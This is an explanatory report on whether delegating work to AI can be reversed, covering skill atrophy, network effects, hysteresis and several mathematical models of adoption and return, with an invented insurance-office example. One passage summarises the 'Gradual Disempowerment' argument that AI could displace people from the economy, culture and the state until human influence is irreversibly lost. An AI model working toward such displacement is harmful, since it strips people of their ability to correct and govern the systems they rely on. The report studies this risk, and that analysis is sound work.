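# Skill loss, network effects and whether delegation to AI can be reversed

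## What would make delegation to AI hard to reverse

Delegation to AI means letting an AI or other automated system do work that a person or organisation used to do. Engineering psychologists, economists and, more recently, researchers on AI risk have asked whether people can reverse it. They all worry that stopping could be much harder than starting, because people lose skills they don't practise and because a tool can become more valuable as more people use it.

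An invented example shows how delegation could become hard to reverse. Ten assessors at an insurance office read storm-damage claims, decide what each policy covers and write to the customers. The insurer considers an AI system that could draft these decisions but finds it too expensive. When the supplier halves the price, the insurer signs up, and from then on the assessors only approve the system's drafts. In the first year they spot its errors easily because they have years of casework experience. Three of them then retire, and the manager does not replace them. She also stops hiring trainees, because the system now handles the simple claims on which they used to learn. Builders who work for several insurers begin to file their damage reports in a format that suits such systems but is tedious for people to read. After five years the supplier returns the price to its original level. The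 manager would like to go back to working by hand, as the office preferred to do when the system last cost that much. But her seven remaining assessors have not decided a hard claim without a draft for years, and nobody is in training.

The assessors have suffered skill atrophy, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided through lack of practice. The builders' new format produces a network effect, a rise in the value of using something because more people use it. Railways are a standard case. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic-history site EH.Net, explains that a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the lines it connects to have the same one. The manager's switching cost, which is what a user must pay or forgo to change ways of working, consists of retraining, new salaries and months of slow work.

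Suppose a second insurer across town missed the half-price offer. It could buy the same system at the same price as the first insurer, but it has no reason to because its assessors are still in practice. The first insurer keeps using the system because its assessors are out of practice. This is bistability, which means that two different stable states, here low and high AI use, are possible under the same conditions. The first insurer also shows hysteresis, which means that its present state depends on past conditions, so it does not return to its old way of working when the old price returns.

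### The two loops

The claim that delegation is hard to reverse rests on two feedback loops, either of which could run without the other. In the first, delegation reduces practice and staffing, so unaided work gets worse and delegation becomes more attractive. In the second, wider use increases the advantage of using AI, which draws in more users.

The first half of the skill loop is older than modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described process plants where computers had taken over routine control and human operators stood by for emergencies. An experienced operator can move such a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching a screen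 may have become a beginner again. Knowledge of the plant also fades, since people recall best what they use often. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

She concluded that the most reliable automation, which rarely needs operators to intervene, may require the most spending on their training. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impossible. She also knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process back to manual. Her argument rests on comparisons between experienced and inexperienced operators and on general findings about memory and attention. She did not follow the same people before and after automation, so the paper offers a mechanism for skill loss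 but no estimate of its rate.

Bainbridge also left open the second half of the loop, in which lost skill leads people to delegate more. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) includes it in a mathematical model. Each simulated person works either with or without AI, gaining skill while working without it and losing skill while relying on it. Each person occasionally looks at a randomly chosen peer and tends to copy that peer's way of working if it pays better. As skills fade among those who work without AI, fewer people see a reason to copy them. In this model, the skill loop produces bistability even without a network effect. The loop doesn't change how beneficial AI must be for practised people to adopt it, but it means the benefit must fall further before dependent people give it up.

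The second loop comes from the economics of increasing returns. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled people choosing between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. If several early users happen to pick one technology, it improves, and a later user who would have chosen its rival may pick it instead. Arthur showed that such chance events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily the efficient one, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies do not easily dislodge it. Four leading journals rejected an earlier version of the argument, his 1983 paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's profile *W. Brian Arthur*. Economists accepted the argument when they saw that high-technology markets behave this way.

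Unaided work fits Arthur's scheme as one of the competing technologies. Like the others, it is better where many people do it, because they stay in practice and teach beginners, and it gets worse as people stop doing it.

Wider use is less certain to make AI more valuable than the theory of increasing returns might suggest. More users could bring a supplier more revenue and bring everyone more compatible formats. But Lambiotte's model includes an opposing effect he calls crowding, in which the value of AI-assisted work falls as more people produce similar work with it. A hundred firms that send out near-identical AI-written proposals gain less from them than the first firm did. Crowding weakens the lock-in that skill loss creates, and if it is strong enough, the simulated population settles at partial use, with some people using AI and others working without it. Whether AI becomes more valuable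 with wider use therefore needs separate evidence in each field.

### Why people might not go back

Continued use of AI does not by itself show that either loop is operating. The simplest alternative explanation is that AI is still better. If the supplier in the example had kept its price low, the office would have stayed with the system even if its assessors had lost none of their skill.

AI-assisted work has to be compared with practised unaided work, however. Suppose an hour of a practised assessor's unaided work is worth 100 and an hour of AI-assisted work is worth 90, so the office works by hand. The value of AI-assisted work then rises to 120, the office delegates, and over the years its unaided work sinks to 60. If AI-assisted work then drops back to 90, it is still worth more than the assessors' unaided work, but less than their unaided work was worth before the office delegated.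 A manager who looks only at the present would correctly say that AI-assisted work is better, but it is better because the office let its own ability decline.

Sunk investment could also make delegation hard to reverse, even without any loss of skill. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied a firm that must pay to enter a market and pay again to leave it, while the price of its product moves up and down at random. Suppose the firm has running costs of 100 a year, an entry cost of 200, an exit cost of 100 and an interest rate of 5 per cent. Dixit's result is that it enters only at some price above 110, which is its running costs plus interest on the entry cost, and leaves only at some price below 95, which is its running costs minus interest on the exit cost. At a price of 100, it therefore stays in the market only if it is already there. Uncertainty widens the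 gap beyond the interest charges, because a firm that waits may learn that the price has turned. In Dixit's calculations, the effect was significant even when the sunk costs were small.

Dixit calls this gap hysteresis, and it fits the general definition, but here it comes from skill loss rather than sunk costs. Sunk costs discourage change in both directions. An insurer that faces a large installation bill, for example, is slow to adopt AI and then slow to drop it. Skill loss only discourages dropping AI. In Lambiotte's model, adopting AI carries no penalty, but the penalty for leaving grows the longer a person has relied on it, unlike a fixed cancellation fee.

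These differences suggest a test, which is to raise the benefit of AI for a while, lower it to its old value, and see whether use and skill return to their earlier levels. If use falls back, people were using AI only while it was better, and there was no lock-in. If use stays high, some lasting effect of the period of high benefit is keeping it there. Measuring how well staff work without AI then helps to identify the cause, which is likely to be atrophy if they have become worse and contracts, equipment or a network effect if they have not.

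Lambiotte ran such a test on 10,000 simulated people. On his scale, an expert's unaided work is worth 1. AI-assisted work began at 0.6, and most people worked without it. He raised its value to 1.2 for a limited time, then returned it to 0.6 and ran the simulation for a long period afterwards. When the boost lasted 15 units of time, AI use fell back in all 20 runs. At 16 units it stayed high in 30 per cent of runs, and from 17 units on it stayed high in all of them. If people reconsider their way of working about once a week, the critical length is around four months. Lambiotte did not calibrate the model against data, so this figure is an illustration of the mechanism, not a forecast. In the model, a temporary advantage can have a permanent effect, and a slightly longer boost can be enough to cause it.

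The test is hard to carry out outside a simulation, because AI systems have mostly been improving and nobody can return their benefit to an earlier level for an experiment. The nearest real event would be the end of a period of low prices, which the economics of switching costs gives a reason to expect. Klemperer's *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987) pointed out that products which are alike before purchase stop being alike once a customer has bought one, because switching then means learning a new product, paying for the transaction or giving up a loyalty discount. Sellers who expect to profit later from customers who cannot easily leave compete hard for them at the start. *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey by Farrell and Klemperer, has a part headed "Bargains followed by ripoffs". Klemperer's customers have to learn an unfamiliar product when they switch, whereas someone who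 leaves AI has to relearn work that they, or their office, once knew.

### Who loses the skill, and who decides to return

The manager in the example wanted her work back and could take as long as she liked over it. Such a voluntary return depends on whether people think unaided work is worth the effort, including the effort of getting back into practice. In a forced withdrawal, people lose the tool whether or not they are ready, because the service fails, the supplier closes or a regulator forbids its use. A forced withdrawal shows how much skill people have left at that point, but not what they would have chosen. If it lasts long enough, it can also restore skill by making everyone practise. An office could therefore cope with a week's outage and still never choose to give up AI, or want to give it up but be unable to get through the first month.

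How easily a lost skill can be recovered also depends on whether a person, an organisation or a profession has lost it. A person who is out of practice may recover through relearning, which often takes less time than learning did at first. An organisation can lose an ability even when no individual has, because the people who had it have left and their posts no longer exist. It can recover by hiring, as long as other firms still have such people. A profession has no outside supply to draw on. Once it stops providing the junior posts and supervised practice that produce experts, the ability lasts only as long as the careers of those who already have it. In 1983, Bainbridge reported a concern that former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of the day with skills that their successors would not have. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston hospital, calls the same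 prospect among medical students "never-skilling", in an interview with *The New York Times* quoted in The Week's *Deskilling*.

The broadest version of the concern is about whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could displace people step by step from the economy, culture and the state, and that this could end in an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence over them. They describe a skill loop, which they call "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in human abilities because they expect AI to take over the work, and this makes the takeover more likely. The loop can therefore begin before AI is good at the work. They also expect network effects in culture. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI systems, people who abstain lose touch with others, and parts of culture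 might become as hard to enter without AI as a legal system is without a lawyer. They warn that the process may undermine the ways societies usually correct their mistakes and that recovery could become impossible, though they say intervention is still possible now. Their argument is based on incentives, and they do not measure how fast any of this happens. The loss of influence they describe is also a larger matter than the loss of a skill and does not automatically follow from it.

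### Skills that people gave up without harm

An essay in *The Atlantic*, which The Week quotes at length, makes the case against alarm over AI that many abilities have disappeared, or nearly so, and few people want them back. Writing weakened the habit of memorising but made new kinds of analysis possible. Calculators weakened mental arithmetic but allowed more people to do mathematics. On this view, a worker who becomes slightly worse without the tool and much better with it has made a good trade, and regret over losing abilities that took years to acquire is mostly sentiment.

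Irreversibility is not a harm in itself. A society that cannot go back to memorising its laws, for example, has lost nothing it needs. Keeping an old skill alive also takes hours of practice and wages for people who work more slowly than a machine, and an office that does this for every task it delegates will waste much of what delegation saves.

Calculators, though, are cheap, come from many makers and seldom fail, and few users need to check their answers by hand. The same essay concedes that supervising an automated system is different, and compares supervisors to a lifeguard who watches good swimmers most days but must still act quickly and well on the rare day when someone is drowning. The Week cites a more ordinary case from *The New York Times*. Not every health system has AI tools, and a doctor who is used to one may move to an employer who expects her to work without it. Skill loss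 is harmful, then, where the tool may be missing when someone needs the work done, or where its user has to notice its mistakes. The insurance office meets both conditions, because its supplier can change the price at will and its assessors sign every decision that the system drafts.

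## How skill loss and network effects separate the point of adoption from the point of return

People who work unaided take up AI once its benefit rises above the threshold of adoption, and people who rely on AI go back to unaided work once that benefit falls below the threshold of return. If the two thresholds are equal, delegation is reversible, because taking away the extra benefit that led people to adopt AI also leads them to drop it. If the threshold of return is lower, both ways of working are stable at any benefit between the two. The wider this range, the harder it is to leave AI. Simple mathematical models show how much skill loss and network effects each widen it.

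### One person who delegates more when AI does better

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, modelled a learner who faces many similar tasks and hands some of them to an AI. The learner's skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the best possible unaided performance. Delegation, p, is the share of tasks that go to the AI. The AI has a fixed skill of its own, θₐ. Skill changes at the rate

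dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

The two terms in square brackets represent the opposing effects of practice and disuse. The practice term, (1 − p)(1 − θ), is large when the learner does most tasks unaided and still has much to learn. The disuse term, Δpθ, is large when the learner delegates a lot and has much skill to lose. Δ is the strength of decay. The factor in front, θ(1 − θ), keeps skill between 0 and 1. Huang and Vishnoi chose it for mathematical reasons, not because people are known to learn that way.

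Delegation changes at the rate

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

Here (1 − θ)² measures how far the learner's unaided work falls short of perfect, and (1 − θₐ)² does the same for the AI's work. The bracket is positive when the AI does better, so delegation grows, and negative when the learner does better, so delegation shrinks. The constant κ sets how fast habits change. The learner reacts only to present results and ignores how delegation will affect future skill.

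If an employer fixes the share p of work that is delegated, only the skill equation matters. A beginner improves because practice outweighs disuse when there is little skill to lose, while an expert gets worse until practice and disuse balance. Both end up at the same skill, (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), where Δ is the decay strength. With Δ = 2, delegating one task in five leads to a skill of two thirds, and delegating half of all tasks leads to one third. If the employer later cuts the share back to one in five, skill climbs back to two thirds. Fixed delegation can therefore reduce skill a lot, but it produces no hysteresis.

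The outcome changes when the learner decides how much to delegate by comparing the AI's results with their own. In Huang and Vishnoi's default case, the AI has a skill of 0.5 and the decay strength is 2. Skill and delegation can then both hold steady at intermediate levels only if the learner's skill is also 0.5 and delegation is one third. At that skill, neither way of working looks better, and at that level of delegation, practice exactly offsets disuse. This balance is a saddle point, which means that small disturbances usually upset it. If skill slips to 0.49, the AI does slightly better, so the learner delegates more, practises less and loses more skill, ending at full delegation and no skill. If skill rises to 0.51 instead, the learner delegates less, practises more and ends at full skill and no delegation.

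A curve through the saddle divides the starting points that lead to high skill from those that lead to low skill. It slopes upwards, so a skilled person can start with more delegation than a beginner and still recover. A beginner can end up at zero skill after modest use, and so can an expert who relies on AI heavily enough at the start. Huang and Vishnoi proved that better AI lowers the curve, so more learners end up with low skill. According to their formula, raising the AI's skill from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the saddle to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation of one ninth.

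They also compared each learner with an identical twin who never uses AI. A learner who starts out worse than the AI may do better than the twin for a while, but the twin eventually overtakes the learner permanently. This result depends on the assumption that practice eventually makes anyone better than the AI. If the AI does the work perfectly, the twin never gains a lasting lead, and the loss of skill does no harm as long as the AI is available.

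The model also gives thresholds for one person. Someone at full skill has no reason to delegate until the AI's skill reaches 1. Someone who delegates everything has a reason to stop only if the AI becomes worse than her own remaining skill. In the main version of the model, that remaining skill is zero, so she has no reason to stop even if the AI is very poor. In a more general version, disuse erodes skill only down to some floor, and that floor is her threshold of return.

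Huang and Vishnoi tried many variations of their model, including several skills at once, noisy feedback and learners who misjudge the AI. The two stable outcomes persisted, though for some variations the evidence is from simulations instead of proofs. When learners could also learn by studying the AI's output, the low-skill outcome left them with some skill. If studying builds skill as strongly as disuse erodes it, they keep half the AI's skill. Making delegation less worthwhile has the same effect as making the AI less skilled, so some learners who would have lost their skill keep it. The result does not depend on one exact equation, but Huang and Vishnoi describe the model as stylised and have not fitted it to data on real people, so it does not show that people delegate in this way.

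### A population that copies what pays

Most people don't decide how to work from their own results alone. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) modelled a population whose members, as in Lambiotte's model, work either unaided or with AI and tend to copy colleagues who do better. The value of unaided work is b_h × s, where s is the person's own skill and b_h is the value of an expert's unaided work. The value of AI-assisted work is b_a − cx, where b_a is its value to a sole user, x is the fraction of people who use AI, and c is how strongly crowding reduces that value.

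People also occasionally switch for no particular reason. Skill moves towards 1 in people who work unaided and towards a floor, η, in people who use AI. The floor is the skill someone keeps after relying on AI for a very long time.

The crowding term reflects the value of originality. Frigerio and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which access to AI improved individual short stories but made them more alike.

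The average skill of the population follows from simple arithmetic. If 30 people in 100 use AI and the floor is 0.4, then 70 people are moving towards a skill of 1 and 30 towards 0.4, so the average settles at 0.82. In general, it settles at

(1 − x) × 1 + x × η = 1 − (1 − η)x

This holds even if individuals keep switching between using AI and not using it, as long as the share of AI users stays the same. When a person switches, her skill stays at its current level at first, then starts moving in the opposite direction.

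The advantage of AI-assisted work is its pay minus the pay for unaided work. If average skill stands in for the skill of the people who work unaided, the advantage is

b_a − cx − b_h[1 − (1 − η)x] = b_a − b_h + Γx, where Γ = b_h(1 − η) − c

The feedback term Γ (gamma) measures how much the advantage of AI grows as adoption goes from nobody to everybody. Skill loss increases Γ and crowding reduces it. If Γ is positive, adoption encourages further adoption, and two states are stable over a range of benefits. If Γ is negative, crowding outweighs skill loss and there is no lock-in.

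The formula also gives both thresholds. When nobody uses AI, x is 0 and AI-assisted work yields more only if b_a exceeds b_h. When everybody uses it, x is 1 and unaided work yields more only if b_a is below b_hη + c. The thresholds differ by Γ.

Frigerio and colleagues considered a case where an expert's work is worth 1, the skill floor is 0 and crowding is 0.25. If people only copied one another, the thresholds for adoption and return would be 1 and 0.25. They added a low rate of spontaneous switching, which keeps a few people trying the alternative and makes each state slightly easier to leave. Adoption then jumped when the benefit rose to 0.925 and collapsed when it fell to 0.325. Mathematicians call these two turning points folds.

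This calculation exaggerates the lock-in because people who still work unaided stay in practice and are more skilled than average. Colleagues who compare pay with them see earnings that fall more slowly than average skill does. When Frigerio and colleagues gave each of 4,000 simulated people a separate skill, the range with two stable states narrowed from a width of 0.60 to 0.17, running from 0.79 to 0.96.

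How far the range narrows depends on ρ (rho), the speed at which skills change divided by the speed at which people change their way of working. The part of Γ that comes from skill loss is divided by 1 + ρ. If people switch back and forth every few days, ρ is close to zero, everyone has a similar mixture of practice and disuse, and the average is a good guide. If they stay with one way of working for months, ρ can be 1 or more. In the case above, hysteresis disappears once ρ reaches about 2.8. These timescales are based on earlier studies of skill decay, which suggest that unpractised cognitive skills lose half their strength in weeks to months.

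Weaker lock-in comes with greater inequality. In another set of simulations, about 40 per cent of people used AI and average skill was about 0.6 in every case. Nearly everyone had a skill near 0.6 when people switched often, but when they rarely switched, most were close to either expert level or the floor. These two populations would look the same in a survey that recorded only AI use and average skill.

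In the paper's model, more diverse AI output makes AI harder to leave. Crowding is stronger when AI-assisted work is concentrated in fewer kinds of output, and making the output more diverse cut crowding from 0.25 to 0.10. The benefit of AI then had to fall to 0.65, rather than 0.79, before people returned to unaided work, while the benefit at which they adopted AI barely moved, from 0.96 to 0.95. Crowding hardly affects early adopters because they have few competitors, but it has a larger effect when nearly everyone uses AI. Reducing it therefore mostly benefits people who already rely on AI. Frigerio and colleagues do not recommend uniform output. They held the benefit to a lone user fixed, but more diverse output might well raise it.

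Other models from 2026 also have tipping points and hysteresis, including one of a single user's reliance on a tool and one of the social spread of language models. Their agreement is only limited support, because all these models assume that reliance reduces ability, and none of them establishes how large that loss is in a real job.

### Adding a network gain

The model by Frigerio and colleagues includes crowding but no network gain. Reversing the sign of the crowding term turns it into a network gain. The payoff from AI-assisted work is then b + nx, where b is its net benefit to a lone user, n is the extra value it gains when everyone uses it, and x is the share of people using it. The sign change, the values below and the arithmetic are this report's own illustration and do not describe any real workplace.

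Let an expert's unaided work be worth 1, the skill floor be 0.4 and the network gain at full adoption be 0.5. Leave out crowding and spontaneous switching, and let average skill stand in for the skill of unaided workers. The advantage of AI-assisted work is then

b − 1 + 0.6x + 0.5x

The term 0.6x comes from skill loss and 0.5x from the network gain. Either can be removed to see what the other does alone.

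| Loops in operation | Threshold of adoption | Threshold of return | Tipping level of adoption at a benefit of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | none |
| Network gain only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Skill loss only | 1 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Both | 1 | −0.1 | 0.36 |

The threshold of adoption is always 1, because neither skill loss nor network effects make AI more attractive to the first user. Her colleagues are all still in practice, and there are no other users for her to benefit from.

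Once everyone uses AI, the point at which people return to unaided work depends on what they would give up by leaving. If there is only a network gain, people keep their full skill, so unaided work is worth 1 and AI-assisted work is worth b + 0.5. They go back if b falls below 0.5. If there is only skill loss, unaided work is worth 0.4 and AI-assisted work is worth b, so they go back if b falls below 0.4. In both cases people can be brought back, but only if b falls well below the level at which they adopted AI.

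With both loops, AI-assisted work is worth b + 0.5 and unaided work is worth 0.4. Even if b falls to zero, so that the tool is worthless to anyone using it alone, people who use it together still get 0.5 and would not choose to return to unaided work. The supplier could even charge up to 0.1 more than the tool would be worth to a lone user without anyone leaving.

This outcome occurs only if the network gain at full adoption is larger than the skill floor. If the gain were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the threshold of return would be 0.1, and people would go back if the benefit fell below that. If the network gain were replaced by a crowding loss of 0.25, the threshold would be 0.65.

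The last column of the table shows what happens between the thresholds, at a benefit of 0.6. The tipping level is the share of people using AI at which AI-assisted and unaided work are equally worthwhile. Below it, people drift back to unaided work, and above it, they drift towards AI. It equals the shortfall in the benefit, here 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, divided by the strength of the loops. In an office of 100, that is 80 people with a network gain only (0.4/0.5), about 67 with skill loss only (0.4/0.6), and about 36 with both (0.4/1.1). If neither loop operates, there is no tipping level, and everyone eventually goes back to unaided work.

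These levels apply once skill has adjusted to the amount of AI use. If 40 people in the office with both loops switched to AI overnight, their AI-assisted work would be worth 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, while unaided work would still be worth 1. Adoption would start to fall, even though it was above the tipping level of 36, because skills would not yet have faded.

### Why the two effects add up

In this model, the gap between the thresholds of adoption and return is 0.5 with only a network gain, 0.6 with only skill loss and 1.1 with both. The effects add because skill loss lowers the value of unaided work and the network gain raises the value of AI-assisted work, each in proportion to adoption and without changing the size of the other. The permanent lock-in therefore doesn't require the loops to interact, since each lowers the threshold of return part of the way to zero and together they lower it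 below zero.

In a real workplace, the two effects could influence each other. At the insurance office described earlier, the builders' new report format suited AI but was tedious for people to read, so wider use of AI both slowed unaided work and made AI-assisted work more valuable, which would widen the gap further. Skill loss could also shrink the network gain if users benefit from a shared pool of AI-written records only as long as someone can spot the errors in them.

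The network gain need not grow linearly with adoption either. If it grew with the square of adoption and still reached 0.5 at full adoption, the thresholds would stay the same, because they depend only on what happens when nobody or everybody uses AI. The tipping level with both loops would rise from 0.36 to 0.48, because a small group of users would gain little from one another.

Using average skill matters more. If ρ is 1, the correction by Frigerio and colleagues halves the skill term from 0.6 to 0.3, and the threshold of return with both loops rises from −0.1 to 0.2. A population could then go back voluntarily if the benefit fell far enough. This happens because the few people who still work unaided have an average skill of 0.7, and dependent users who compare payoffs with them see that unaided work can be worth 0.7.

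But a user who copies them will not earn 0.7 at first, because her unaided work is worth only 0.4 until she is back in practice. Frigerio and colleagues acknowledge that people in their model copy a way of working without allowing for their own skill, and that a different rule could change the results. The threshold of −0.1 is the better guide if dependent users judge by what they themselves would earn at first, and 0.2 is the better guide if they judge by the practised colleagues they can see and are willing to work through a poor start.

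### Why a forced shutdown is different

All these thresholds apply to people who are free to leave while others keep using AI. At a benefit of 0.6 with both loops, a person who leaves alone gives up work worth 1.1 for work worth 0.4, and everyone else keeps the network gain. In a forced withdrawal, everyone loses the tool at once, so the network gain disappears.

Output would at first fall just as far, from 1.1 to 0.4. But in the skill equation that Frigerio and colleagues use, unaided practice closes half the remaining gap to full skill in each half-life, which is the time an unpractised skill takes to lose half of what it can lose. If relearning is as fast as forgetting, skill would rise from 0.4 to 0.7 after one half-life and to 0.85 after two, so a population that would never have gone back to unaided work by choice would recover most of its skill.

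If the tool then came back with the same benefit of 0.6, people might not take it up again. The first person to resume would have no fellow users, so AI-assisted work would be worth only 0.6 to her. Unaided skill passes that level about 0.6 half-lives into the shutdown, or after six weeks if the half-life is ten weeks. After a longer shutdown, nobody would gain by resuming alone. But if everyone resumed on the same day, the network gain would return and AI-assisted work would be worth 1.1, which is more than even fully recovered experts would earn without AI.

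## What decides whether a population can go back to unassisted work

A forced shutdown makes everyone relearn at the same time, but a voluntary return has to start with a holdout, meaning someone who works without AI where nearly everyone else relies on it. Lambiotte worked out when a few holdouts can bring the rest of a population back with them.

### One holdout among AI users

In this model an expert's unaided work is worth 1, and people who have relied on AI for a very long time have no unaided skill left. AI-assisted work is worth b, whoever does it. Suppose b is 0.6, people reconsider how they work about once a week, and a long-term user stops using AI. Her unaided work is worth nothing at first. In the default case, practice brings her skill to about 0.18 after one week, 0.45 after three and 0.63 after five.

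She may not last that long. Each time she reconsiders, she compares her earnings with those of a randomly chosen colleague, and the chance that she copies the colleague is

0.5 + 0.4 × (colleague's earnings − her earnings)

On her first day this chance is 0.74. At full skill it would still be 0.34, because people in the model often copy colleagues who earn less than they do.

Her colleagues make the same comparison. Each looks at one other person a week, so on average about one person a week looks at her. The same formula with the earnings swapped gives the chance that this person copies her, which is 0.26 on her first day and would be 0.66 at full skill.

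Unaided work spreads if each holdout converts more than one colleague before she goes back to AI. Each week she has about one opportunity to give up and one to win a convert, so the outcome depends on which is more likely on average. Both probabilities are linear in her skill, so only her average skill over the whole attempt matters. If that average equals b, the value of AI-assisted work, both probabilities average 0.5 and she can expect to win one convert before giving up. If it is higher, she can expect to win more than one. A population therefore returns to unaided work only if a holdout's average skill exceeds b.

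A holdout's average skill also depends on b, because holdouts go back to a more valuable tool sooner. When b is 0.6, Lambiotte's formula gives an average skill of about 0.26. The typical holdout gives up after a week and a half, having converted 0.57 colleagues, and since her converts also start with almost no skill, the movement dies out. When b is 0.2, the average skill is about 0.36 and each holdout converts 1.3 colleagues, so the movement grows. The threshold of return is at a b of 0.32, where the movement neither grows nor shrinks. To check this threshold, Lambiotte placed 20 holdouts without skill among 10,000 simulated AI users. Their chance of bringing the population back fell to zero as b rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

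### The speed of relearning and the speed of forgetting

If skills come back twice as fast, the threshold of return rises from 0.32 to 0.49, so the benefit of AI does not have to fall as far before people go back. The speed at which AI users lose skill does not affect this threshold. By the time everyone depends on AI, their skill has already gone, and a person who works without AI is affected only by how fast she relearns. In the same simulations, the threshold did not change when skill eroded four times as fast.

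The outcome depends on how much a holdout relearns between reconsiderations, so reconsidering half as often has the same effect as relearning twice as fast. In the model, the threshold would also rise to 0.49 if people agreed to try unaided work for two weeks at a time instead of one.

The speed of forgetting matters earlier, while some people still work unaided. At a benefit of 0.6, the tipping level of adoption is 71 AI users in 100 when skill erodes at half the default speed, 59 at the default speed and 48 at twice that speed. When people forget faster, those who return from AI to unaided work bring back less skill. Unaided workers are then less skilled at any given level of adoption, so fewer AI users are enough to tip the population into dependence.

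In the earlier worked example with skill loss only, the threshold of return was the skill floor, 0.4. That is correct if holdouts give up before they relearn anything, but any recovery raises the threshold. When earnings have little influence on whom people copy, a holdout recovers on average ρ/(1 + ρ) of the skill she has lost, where ρ is the speed of skill change divided by the speed at which people change their way of working. In Lambiotte's default case, ρ is 0.4, so she recovers on average 29 per cent of the lost 0.6, which raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.57. The amount of skill that dependent people keep therefore affects whether they can return, even though the speed at which they lost the rest does not.

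### Who still has the skill

Two offices with the same number of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states. In a hypothetical pair, each office has 100 people, 70 of whom use AI. In each, 60 of the 100 are experts with full unaided skill, the other 40 have none, and AI-assisted work is worth 0.6. In the first office, 27 of the 30 people who work unaided are experts, as are 33 of the AI users. In the second, only 15 of the unaided workers are experts, and the other 45 experts use AI. According to the dividing line Lambiotte found in simulations of 5,000 people, the first office returns to unaided work and the second ends with everyone using AI.

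The difference arises because people judge unaided work by the colleagues they see doing it. An expert who uses AI gives nobody a reason to stop using it, and her skill fades until she switches back. In this case, a unit of skill held by an AI user has about a third as much influence as a unit held by someone who works unaided. This ratio rises to about 0.4 if skill erodes half as fast and falls to 0.2 if it erodes twice as fast.

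A survey of average skill would therefore give a poor forecast. In the simulations that began with 70 per cent adoption, average skill correctly predicted the outcome of 86 per cent of runs, compared with 71 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Lambiotte correctly predicted 97 per cent by tracking each group's average skill separately, along with the spread of skill among unaided workers. The spread matters because the weakest unaided workers take up AI first, which raises the average skill of those who remain.

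### How long an advantage must last

The speed of forgetting also affects how long a temporary advantage must last to lock people in. In the boost experiment described earlier, the critical length was about 16 time units. It rose to about 37 when skill eroded at a quarter of the default speed, and fell to 11 at four times the default speed. Even faster forgetting doesn't shorten it much further, because AI use still needs time to spread from the few people who use it at the start. When Lambiotte reduced the number of people who randomly try the alternative, spreading took longer and the critical length rose to about 24.

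The same delay can make lock-in look stronger than it is. Lambiotte also raised the benefit of AI gradually from 0.1 to 1.2 and later lowered it at the same speed. When each change took the equivalent of two years, AI use did not reach half the population until the benefit was 1.11, and it did not fall below half again until the benefit was down to 0.19. The true thresholds in that version of the model were 0.82 and 0.48, so most of the apparent gap came from people reacting slowly, which delays their leaving a worse tool but does not prevent it.

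### What makes the range narrower

The range of 0.32 to 1 applies if people only copy one another. Lambiotte also allows for exploration, the spontaneous switching described earlier, which represents curiosity, newcomers and temporary loss of the tool. If people who are reconsidering pick a way of working at random 2 per cent of the time, the range narrows to between 0.48 and 0.82.

Crowding raises the threshold of return by as much as it lowers the value of AI-assisted work, as it does in the model by Frigerio and colleagues. If that value falls by 0.3 when everyone uses AI, the threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.62. A network gain would lower the threshold in the same way. In the default case without exploration, a gain of more than 0.32 would therefore keep everyone on a tool that was worthless to a lone user.

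Tools that reward the user's own skill also narrow the range. Lambiotte added a skill bonus to the value of AI-assisted work, in a version with mild crowding and 2 per cent exploration. The width of the range fell from 0.24 with no bonus to 0.14 when full skill added 0.2, and to 0.05 when it added 0.4. This narrowing probably does little to help dependent people return. Experts get more value from such a tool, so they adopt it at a lower benefit, which lowers the top of the range. Someone with no skill left gets no bonus and has as much reason as before to keep using AI.

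All these numbers depend on how people copy one another. When Lambiotte let people copy only those who earned more, two stable states remained, but the range was slightly narrower and a core of highly skilled people kept working unaided.

### A model in which lost skill hardly returns

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reached a much bleaker conclusion, that a society which has fully delegated an ability may be practically unable to recover it. Their equation for human capability, H, is

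dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Here D is the share of tasks delegated, α is the speed of learning and β is the speed of forgetting. The constant ε, set at 0.01, allows some learning even when skill is zero.

The bleak conclusion comes from the factor (H + ε), which makes learning roughly proportional to the skill that remains. If AI is withdrawn completely (D = 0), a person who has lost all capability begins to regain it at 0.0005 per unit of time, using the paper's learning rate of 0.05. In Lambiotte's equation, where learning is proportional to the skill still missing, the same learning rate gives 0.05 per unit of time, a hundred times faster. Reaching half of full capability takes about 92 time units in the first equation and 14 in the second. Huang and Vishnoi's model also makes learning very slow near zero skill.

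Park and colleagues justify their choice by noting that learning builds on what a person already knows, as calculus builds on algebra. But beginners do become experts when somebody teaches them, and ε in the equation has to represent all of that teaching. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the paper's recovery time from 77.8 units to 28. A profession that still has teachers, manuals and apprenticeships may therefore recover much faster than one that has lost them, and the paper recommends protecting these institutions.

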